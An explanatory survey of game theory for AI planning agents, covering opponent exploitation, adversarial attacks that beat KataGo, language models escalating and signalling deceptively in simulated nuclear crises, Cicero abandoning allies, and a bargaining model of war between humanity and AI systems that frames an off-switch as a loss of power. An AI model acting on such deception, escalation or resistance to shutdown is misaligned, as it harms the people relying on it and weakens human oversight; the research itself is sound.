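Restricted Nash response, which Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling introduced in 2007, is one way of choosing a compromise. The planner assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and is otherwise free to play the most damaging reply, then solves the resulting game. Setting *p* to 0 gives the equilibrium strategy, and 1 gives the best response to the model. In the two-target game, raising the chance of striking A gains 0.6 per unit if the model is right and loses 1 per unit if the defender is free to respond.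 This is worthwhile only if 0.6*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.625. The attacker should therefore play his equilibrium strategy if *p* is below 0.625 and always strike A if it is higher.

Larger games have many useful strategies between the safest one and the one that profits most against the model. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that for some values of *p*, its method makes a player much less exploitable while giving up little profit. The method guarantees that no strategy with the same worst case gains more against the model, but whether that worst case is acceptable depends on the planner's choice of *p*.

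A planner can also limit the worst case directly. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) starts from a strategy that guarantees an average of at least *v* and sets a safety budget ρ. The agent may then use any strategy *x* that satisfies

min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *v* − ρ

With a budget of 0.25, the attacker in the two-target game can strike A half the time and gain 0.9. A bad model can reduce his average gain, but not below 0.5. The limit also covers strategies that the agent uses only to gather information, which poker players need because an opponent who folds doesn't show his cards. However, the budget applies to each game separately, so over 100 games a wrong model could reduce the attacker's total gain by 25.

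*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) combines the two ideas. Its agent counts the opponent's actions, uses the counts to propose restricted responses, and computes the exact worst case for each response before playing it. The method works only in games small enough to solve.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm looked for a way to exploit opponents without any risk to the value of the game, which earlier researchers had conjectured to be impossible. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes their solution, which depends on "gifts", mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. The agent keeps a running total of what it has gained from gifts and never risks more than that.

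The two-target game has no gifts, which are mistakes that raise an equilibrium attacker's average gain. Guarding A 60 per cent of the time doesn't raise it, so the attacker can't exploit that mistake without risk. But suppose the defender can also leave both targets unguarded. On a day when he does, the equilibrium attacker gains 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5 on average, which is 0.75 more than the value of the game. The attacker can risk this surplus by striking A for certain the next day, when the worst result is a gain of 0. If the guard is at A, the surplus is gone and the attacker returns to his equilibrium strategy. If the guard is at B, the attacker gains 3 and his surplus rises to 0.75 + 3 − 0.75 = 3, enough to cover four failed strikes. Over the whole series, his average gain never falls below 0.75 a day, even if the defender planned every mistake as bait.

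*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows that an agent doesn't need gifts if it accepts a small risk. Its method limits the total expected loss to a fixed amount however long the series lasts, while the gain from a weak opponent who doesn't adapt grows with every round. The method suits long series much better than a single battle, which may be over before the agent has learned anything.

### How people depart from equilibrium

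A planner who has seen little of an opponent can start from experimental findings about people in general. A common one is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In level-*k* models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and so on.

Rosemarie Nagel tested this in the 1990s with a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a player at level *k* should guess

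50 × (2/3)<sup>*k*</sup>

In Nagel's guessing game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player expects 22 and guesses 15. In equilibrium everyone guesses 0. Nagel's players averaged about 37 in the first round, with clusters of guesses near 33 and 22. The best guess would have been about 25, and a player who guessed 0 would have lost.

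The model is harder to use in the two-target game. A level-1 defender expects a random attacker and guards A, which is worth more. A level-2 defender expects a level-1 attacker, who strikes A, so he also guards A. A level-3 defender expects the attacker to anticipate this and strike B, so he guards B. The attacker should strike B against the level-2 defender and A against the level-3 defender. If he mistakes a level-2 defender for a level-3 defender, he strikes A, which is guarded, and gains nothing.

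Quantal response models describe a different kind of error. They assume that people make mistakes often when the mistakes are cheap and seldom when they are expensive. The probability of choosing an action *a* with average payoff *u*(*a*) is

*P*(*a*) = e<sup>λ*u*(*a*)</sup> / Σ over all actions *b* of e<sup>λ*u*(*b*)</sup>

If λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, his choices approach the best response. Against the defender who guards A 60 per cent of the time, an attacker with λ = 1 strikes A 65 per cent of the time, and one with λ = 5 strikes it 95 per cent of the time.

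Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published an experiment on such errors in 2001. Two players each chose one of two options. If their choices matched, the first player received 80 cents and the second received 40. If their choices differed, the first received 40 cents and the second received 80. About half of the first players chose each option, as the equilibrium predicts. Goeree and Holt then raised the first player's payment for one of the two matches from 80 cents to 320.

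In equilibrium, the first player should still choose each option half the time, because his probabilities have to leave the second player indifferent. But 96 per cent of the first players chose the option with the large prize. Quantal response predicts a shift in this direction, since a higher payoff makes an action more likely. A second player who expected this shift could earn about 78 cents on average by choosing the other option, compared with 60 at equilibrium. Of the second players, 84 per cent chose it.

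Both experiments show how groups of people behave when a game is new to them. An individual may reason quite differently from the group. Players also learn, and in Nagel's experiment their guesses fell from round to round as they did. Military planners have little data on the enemy commanders they would need to model. *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022) describes a wargame that the US Army Research Laboratory built so that people and programs could play on both sides under uncertainty and deception. Such games can provide many observations of players, but the players are seldom the people an army would have to fight.

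### Attacking a copy

An attacker who obtains a copy of an opponent's program can play against it millions of times and test what it would do in any position, which is impossible with a human general. A program with a fixed neural network also doesn't learn from a defeat, so a trick that works once will probably work again. Randomising its moves gives the program some protection, unless the copy also reproduces the random draws.

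The best evidence on copied programs comes from Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The attackers could run its network on any position but didn't use its internal weights. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

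The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. It exploited a technicality in the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while several of the adversary's stones still stood in its territory, so the territory didn't count. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost every game.

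The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

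Training this adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired program when that program played without search, and 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 searches per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. The original KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games even with 10 million searches per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary is still a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs.

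People could copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against several leading Go programs, so keeping a program secret may not protect it if it shares a weakness with a public one.

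### Repairing the program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a newer KataGo, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 searches per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design.

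| Defended program | Searches per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the top row used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. All the others still used rings. People find the variations equally easy to defend against, but each defended program had learned to handle particular rings, not the general idea. A human expert could reproduce attacks on both KataGo and the vision transformer.

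The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 searches per move won only 4 per cent at 4,096. During the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. They also suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, using methods such as PSRO for training, and building programs that keep learning during use.

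In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had spent months studying the program. He lost the first game, in which KataGo's second move was so unusual that he said it made a month of preparation useless (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He planned to avoid fights and protect his early lead rather than lure the program into a ring.

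Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This makes sense for a program that learned by playing itself, because a gamble that needs the opponent to blunder looks bad against a player as strong as KataGo, even though it may be the best chance against a tired human. The match is weak evidence, since it lasted three games and Shin doubted that he could win consistently with the same handicap.

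### Average strength and worst-case strength

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A rating can't represent this cycle because it gives each player one number based on average results. If an adversary wins most of its games against KataGo, then KataGo is highly exploitable, however high its rating.

Self-play should in theory fix weaknesses, since each player benefits from finding them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that it failed here because KataGo practised against an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses. If neither copy knows how to attack a ring, KataGo won't learn to defend one. The vision transformer had the same weakness, which makes the training method a more likely cause than the type of network. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

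Recent results from other games also show a gap between average and worst-case strength. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched in direct play were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though each exploitability figure came from a single training run. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested agents trained by self-play on Connect Four and Chomp, where a computer can identify the perfect move. The agents could do very well overall and still repeatedly fail to find the exact sequences that perfect play requires.

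An army that buys a planning agent should therefore pay a team to attack a copy of it, and repeat this after every repair, rather than rely only on the agent's record against ordinary opponents. An enemy might find the same attack harder to develop, because the researchers had the real program, unlimited practice and a target that never changed, and an enemy may have none of these. Even Niemeijer, who had three weeks to adapt to Ataraxos, could not run his own copy millions of times.

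### Can language models read an opponent?

A language model might need less practice if it could infer an opponent's habits from a few moves. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this with a repeated game of hide-and-seek. A match lasts 50 rounds, and in each round both players choose one of two places. The seeker gains 1 if both choose the same place and loses 1 if they don't, and the hider's payoff is the reverse. A player who chooses by coin toss every round scores 0 on average against any opponent.

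The models played against several programs. The simplest followed fixed rules, such as repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. Others learned from the model's moves. The most sophisticated in the main tests, ToM2, treated its opponent as also learning about it and tried to reason one step further, much like a higher level in a level-*k* model. The Qwen2.5 models lost to ToM2.

| Model playing against ToM2 | Average score as seeker | Average score as hider |
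|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | −4.9 | −11.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | −13.0 | −16.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, after training on this game | +2.3 | −1.2 |

A score of −16 means winning only 17 rounds out of 50. The largest model did worse than the smallest, and both would have done better by tossing a coin, because ToM2 was exploiting patterns in their choices. Training on past games raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score close to 0, so it learned to avoid being exploited but not to exploit ToM2 much.

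Exploiting a simple habit was easier. A model trained by reinforcement learning scored +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider against the program that repeats after a win and switches after a loss. The same model scored about 0 against ToM2, and −8.6 as seeker and −17.5 as hider against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The score of −17.5 means that GPT-5.4 found the model in about two rounds out of three, so GPT-5.4 could evidently exploit some opponents.

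Xie and colleagues also had the models write down what they thought the opponent's strategy was and predict its next move before choosing. Against ToM2, this raised GPT-5.4's score by 9.0 points per match as hider. The gain of 1.7 as seeker could be due to chance. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did much worse with this format against the repeat-or-switch program, losing 27 points per match as seeker and 32 as hider. However, the two sets of games also differed in other settings.

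The researchers examined the predictions separately, because winning more rounds doesn't prove that a model understands its opponent. They showed GPT-5.4 the record of a game and asked it to estimate the probability that the opponent assigned to each of the other player's moves. Its estimates had more than twice the squared error of always answering 50 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 what the opponent believed, it chose the best action 96 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent. This comparison used only 54 decisions from six matches, but the difference is large.

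GPT-5.4 was therefore much better at using a correct model of its opponent than at building one. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better. An agent can instead leave the inference to an ordinary statistical program, since a smaller model trained specifically to predict these opponents did so better than GPT-5.4 from the same records. This requires many past games against similar opponents, which are easy to arrange in hide-and-seek.

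## Threats, commitments and bargaining

In hide-and-seek, every point the seeker gains is a point the hider loses, so neither has anything to offer the other. States at odds usually have something to offer each other, because a war kills people and destroys property on both sides, and both would be better off if they could agree on its likely result without fighting. An agent in such a conflict has to decide what to threaten and promise, as well as how to fight.

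### What both sides lose by fighting

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard model of this problem in 1995. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains it with two sides, A and B, that dispute resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, war destroys a share *d* of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. On average, war gives A *p*(1 − *d*) and B (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

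Suppose the two sides are equally strong and war would destroy a fifth of the pot. Each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. If A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the range moves up to between 0.72 and 0.92. B can then get at most 0.28 from a deal, but it would expect only 0.08 from fighting. The range is always as wide as *d*, the share of the pot that war would destroy, because that is what the two sides save by not fighting.

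The model assumes that the sides can divide the pot in any proportion and that nobody profits from the fighting itself. It does not determine which deal they will reach. Within the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, one side's gain is the other's loss, and each side can use threats to get a larger share.

### Threats and credibility

The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). If a threat works, the side that made it doesn't have to carry it out. But carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it, and an opponent who knows this may not believe the threat.

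Suppose a defender owns an island and a neighbour is thinking of seizing it.

| What happens | Neighbour's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour stays away | 0 | 2 |
| The neighbour lands and the defender gives in | 2 | 0 |
| The neighbour lands and the defender fights | −2 | −2 |

The defender threatens to fight if the neighbour lands. The threat isn't credible, because once the neighbour has landed, fighting gives the defender −2 and giving in gives him 0. The neighbour can work this out, so he lands.

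Schelling's solution is for the defender to make one of his own options worse. Suppose he publicly pledges to hold the island and would lose allies worth 3 to him if he broke the pledge. Giving in would now leave him with −3, so he would rather fight. The neighbour therefore expects −2 from landing and stays away, and the defender loses nothing by making the pledge. Stationing soldiers on the island without boats to leave in could have the same effect. Such a step is called a commitment because it binds a player to an action in advance, so that the other side must take it into account.

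A commitment only works if the other side learns of it in time. If the neighbour's leader has already promised his public a landing, both sides are committed and each gets −2. The defender must also convince the neighbour that staying away will bring peace, since a neighbour who expects to be attacked anyway has no reason to hold back.

Some threats are too terrible to be credible, because no sane leader would deliberately start a nuclear war over an island. Schelling pointed out that a leader can instead threaten to let things get out of hand. Suppose war would cost the neighbour 10, and the defender responds to a landing with alerts and patrols that create a probability *r* of an accidental war. If there is no war, the neighbour keeps the island. Landing is then worth

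2(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 2 − 12*r*

to him, which is negative if *r* is above 1/6. The defender runs the same risk, so the crisis becomes a contest over who will tolerate more of it. A reputation for recklessness can help to win such a contest, and theorists call this the rationality of irrationality.

### Committing to a mixed strategy

Commitment can also help without any threat. In the next game, a leader chooses a row and a follower chooses a column. The first number in each pair is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

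| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects Up and plays Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can visibly commit to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 3. A promise to play Down would not be enough, because the leader would want to switch to Up once the follower had chosen Right.

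The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If the leader plays Up with probability *p*, the follower gets *p* on average from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so Right is at least as good for the follower as long as *p* is no more than 1/2. When the follower plays Right, the leader gets 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p* on average. An even mix gives the leader 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie by choosing Right. A leader who doesn't want to rely on that can play Up 49 per cent of the time and get 3.49.

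Games in which one side commits first are called Stackelberg games, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Committing first can greatly improve that side's result, but not in two-player zero-sum games, where the minimax theorem gives the same equilibrium value whoever moves first.

The monument and the power station from the section on equilibrium show how much a defender can gain by publishing his schedule. The attacker gains 3 from striking the monument unguarded and the defender loses 1. For the power station, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 3. In equilibrium the defender guards the monument 75 per cent of the time and loses 0.75 on average. Suppose he instead publishes a schedule that guards it 74 per cent of the time. The attacker now gains an average of 3 × 0.26 = 0.78 by striking the monument and 0.74 by striking the power station, so he picks the monument.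 The defender's average loss falls to 0.26 because the attacker now chooses the target that matters less to the defender.

This plan depends on knowing precisely what the attacker wants. If the power station is worth 1.1 to him instead of 1, he strikes it and gains 0.81, and the defender loses 3 × 0.74 = 2.22. Guarding the monument only 60 per cent of the time is safer. The attacker then prefers the monument unless the power station is worth more than 2 to him, and the defender loses 0.4 if he strikes the monument.

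### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport had a problem of this kind. They had too few officers to watch every road and terminal, and anyone planning an attack could study their routine first. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes a program that began scheduling vehicle checkpoints there in August 2007, on a trial basis, and dog patrols that November.

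ARMOR treats the police as the leader. When placing checkpoints, they choose among possible sets of roads to block, and a mixed strategy gives each set a probability. An attacker observes this policy over time and then picks a road or gives up. The payoffs depend on the road's importance and on how likely a checkpoint is to catch the attacker.

The police also don't know what kind of attacker to expect, so the program considers several types with different skills, money and aims. Let *π<sub>t</sub>* be the probability of type *t*, and let *j<sub>t</sub>* be the road that this type would choose after studying the policy. The program looks for the probabilities *x<sub>i</sub>* that maximize

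Σ over types *t* of *π<sub>t</sub>* × Σ over checkpoint sets *i* of *x<sub>i</sub>* × *R<sub>t</sub>*(*i*, *j<sub>t</sub>*)

where *R<sub>t</sub>* is the payoff to the police. The difficulty is that every *j<sub>t</sub>* may change when the probabilities do.

An older exact method merges all the types into a single attacker whose strategy lists a choice for each type. With five types and nine choices for each (eight roads or giving up), that makes 9<sup>5</sup> = 59,049 strategies. ARMOR's solver keeps the types separate and considers only 9 × 5 = 45 choices. Pita and colleagues report that this makes it exponentially faster than the older method, although the general problem is NP-hard, like the assignment of interceptors.

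Officers can override the schedule when they have information the program lacks. ARMOR warns them if their changes spoil the randomness, for example by repeatedly choosing a checkpoint that should be used rarely. The same approach later spread to scheduling US air marshals.

A solver's effect on attackers is harder to measure than its speed, because attacks on airports are so rare that a decade without one would be likely under almost any schedule. The mathematical guarantee also holds only for the payoffs that people enter, and the monument example shows that a small error in these can matter a lot. The case for ARMOR is strongest against its most likely alternative, a routine that an attacker could learn by watching.

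### Language models in simulated crises

At the airport, only one side commits, and it does so openly, whereas in an international crisis both sides make threats and each has to guess what the other really wants. Researchers have tested how language models behave in such crises by having them play the leaders of states.

In an early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, five models ran invented nations. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each simulation began from one of three situations, including a neutral one. The team's summary, Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. The worst model was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which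 people's ratings shape a model's answers. This suggests that RLHF helps, but one model is weak evidence, and newer models have since replaced all five.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a longer and more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

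In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. It then publicly signalled what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each a score that the models could not see. Nuclear alerts and posturing began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic strikes at 850, while all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme than intended.

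| Model | Won–lost without a deadline | Won–lost with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the scale, from 200 to 500, it went further than its signal 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only about half the time. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 earned a reputation for restraint, which its opponents exploited. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end and won six of eight.

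A simple game-theoretic explanation for that change is that players have reason to protect a reputation only while they have turns left to use it, so a known last turn removes the penalty for breaking a pattern of behavior. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed.

He interprets the gaps between signals and actions as deliberate deception, and the models' private reasoning sometimes supports this. But each model saw its opponent's signal and action together, one turn later, so a false signal could not mislead it about the current turn and could only affect the sender's reputation. In one game, GPT-5.2 seemed restrained for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign. Its signal for that turn matched the level of the attack, so the surprise came from its earlier behaviour and not from a false signal.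 An accident then turned the campaign into all-out war.

Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. Credibility did not guarantee peace either. Two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4, and their game ended in turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's signals, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Credibility helps deter an opponent only if the opponent believes it will be safe if it shows restraint but not if it acts aggressively.

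None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules explain much of it, because they gave a model that was trying to win good reasons to escalate and hardly any to concede. In every turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn.

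Payne's most quoted result, that 95 per cent of the games (20 of 21) involved tactical nuclear use, also needs careful reading. That category includes everything from 450 upwards, including threats at 850 and 950 that need not involve any nuclear explosion. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for threats. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times by accident.

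### Thousands of single decisions

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on one decision at a time. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country faced the decision, sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

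In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

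This is far below the rate in Payne's games, but each of those games offered many more opportunities for nuclear use. An average game had about 16 turns and therefore about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. The number of choices may explain part of the difference, but not all of it.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged over the models, the nuclear share was 31 per cent when the adviser worked for North Korea and about 10 per cent when it worked for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different doctrines and some do threaten early nuclear use.

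The language of a prompt can affect a model's decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of nine increasingly hostile rounds and asked for a decision in the tenth, changing only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all nine answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one setting therefore does not reliably predict how a model will behave inside a planning tool.

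Multiple-choice tests may hide a model's willingness to bargain. The original options did not include a conditional offer, which is a basic move in negotiation. In a smaller test, the researchers added "none of the above". Models chose it in 14 of 24 answers to the arms-control scenarios, and all 14 proposed cooperation on conditions.

### Objectives or training data

One explanation for the escalation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons in public, since deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public documents would not learn about them.

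League and Dawson propose a different explanation in a September 2026 article for War on the Rocks. They set up a crisis between two nuclear powers with an old border dispute and let AI players choose their own aims and describe their moves freely. The crisis included demonstrations of nuclear weapons but did not lead to war. They then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and again the players found a way out of the crisis. Finally, they gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

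League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives in a game rather than from the models, but they stress that they ran each version only a few times, too few to decide between the two explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's in having no list of actions to choose from and, at first, no set objectives. Running the same models with and without each of these features would help separate their effects.

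The evidence so far suggests that both explanations are partly right. Models given the same rules behaved very differently in Payne's games, and the eight models in the benchmark disagreed most about escalation, so the rules can't fully explain the behavior. But GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won most games with one, with no change in its training. The practical risk for a military user is much the same either way, because a staff that asks a planning tool how to win a dispute has given it an objective like Red's.

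Panda and Reddie add that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave. In a game with 107 national-security experts, Max Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models' simulated responses could be more aggressive than those of the human teams. Repeating a game many times doesn't solve this problem because, as League and Dawson note, every run of one model has the same biases, so a thousand runs can give a precise answer that is still wrong. To find the bias, researchers have to compare the results with evidence from outside the model.

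### Alliances and Diplomacy

With three or more players, an agent also has to decide whom to trust. Suppose three powers dispute 100 provinces, and any two of them can defeat the third and divide everything. If A and B agree on 50 each, C can offer A 60 and keep 40. B, left with nothing, can then offer C 50. No division is safe, because the power left out can always offer one partner more than its present share and still gain. An alliance lasts only if the partners have another reason to stay in it, such as a common border to defend or the value of a reputation for loyalty.

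The board game Diplomacy is built on this problem. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. They can promise anything, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained a program entirely by self-play for the version without conversation. It played better than people in a two-player variant, where the theory of zero-sum games applies. In the full game, its style did not fit with that of programs trained on human games. The players need a shared convention, like the two ships in the channel, and a program trained only against itself may learn one that works well but that nobody else uses.

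Meta's next program, Cicero, therefore started from records of human play. One part predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, then chose moves that would work well given those predictions. A language model then wrote messages to fit the chosen moves. In 2022, Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Its designers trained it to send messages that matched its plans at the time, but it could later change those plans and abandon an ally. Payne counts Cicero as evidence of both impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive.

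Cicero needed years of specialised work, but in 2025 Alex Duffy and colleagues published software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without special training. Larger models generally did better, but even one with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game. The models played each other, so the games don't show whether a general-purpose model could now match Cicero's results against people.

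### Could AI systems and humans reach a bargain?

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a possible conflict between humanity and future AI systems. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. Since war would damage both sides, the model predicts a deal, but Goldstein argues that the usual conditions for reaching one may be missing.

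The first condition is that the two sides roughly agree about who would win. If each overestimates its own chances, there may be no division that both prefer to war. This happens when their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the pot (*d* = 0.2), the threshold is 25 percentage points. A deal is then impossible if A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and B thinks A has a 40 per cent chance.

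Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind. A benchmark score does not translate into a chance of winning a war, and there would be no earlier wars of the same type to learn from. AI systems may also behave unexpectedly in new conditions. He recognises that the two sides could find the odds hard to estimate and still agree on them, but he thinks they would analyse the evidence differently and that many people would refuse to believe they could lose. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff.

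The second condition is that each side can trust the other to keep the deal. Suppose there is a pot worth 1 this year and another next year, and the winner of a war this year takes both, minus the fifth that the war destroys. Humanity has an 80 per cent chance of winning now but only a 20 per cent chance next year, because AI systems are improving. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.28 to humanity. If it makes peace, it can get at most the whole of this year's pot. Next year the AI systems need to offer it only what it could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.16, so humanity does better by attacking now.

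Both sides would prefer a deal in which the AI systems promised to leave humanity 0.4 next year, but the AI systems would have no reason to keep that promise once they were strong. If humanity's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, peace could be worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to humanity and a deal would be possible. Sudden gains in ability are therefore more dangerous than gradual ones. Some disputes would also be about power itself. An AI system becomes weaker if it accepts an off-switch, as do humans if they let AI systems improve themselves.

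The third condition concerns keeping a war limited. Schelling argued that enemies can do this without a formal agreement if there is some obvious place to stop, such as a river, a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Theorists call these focal points. Goldstein uses the following payoffs:

| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
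| Limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

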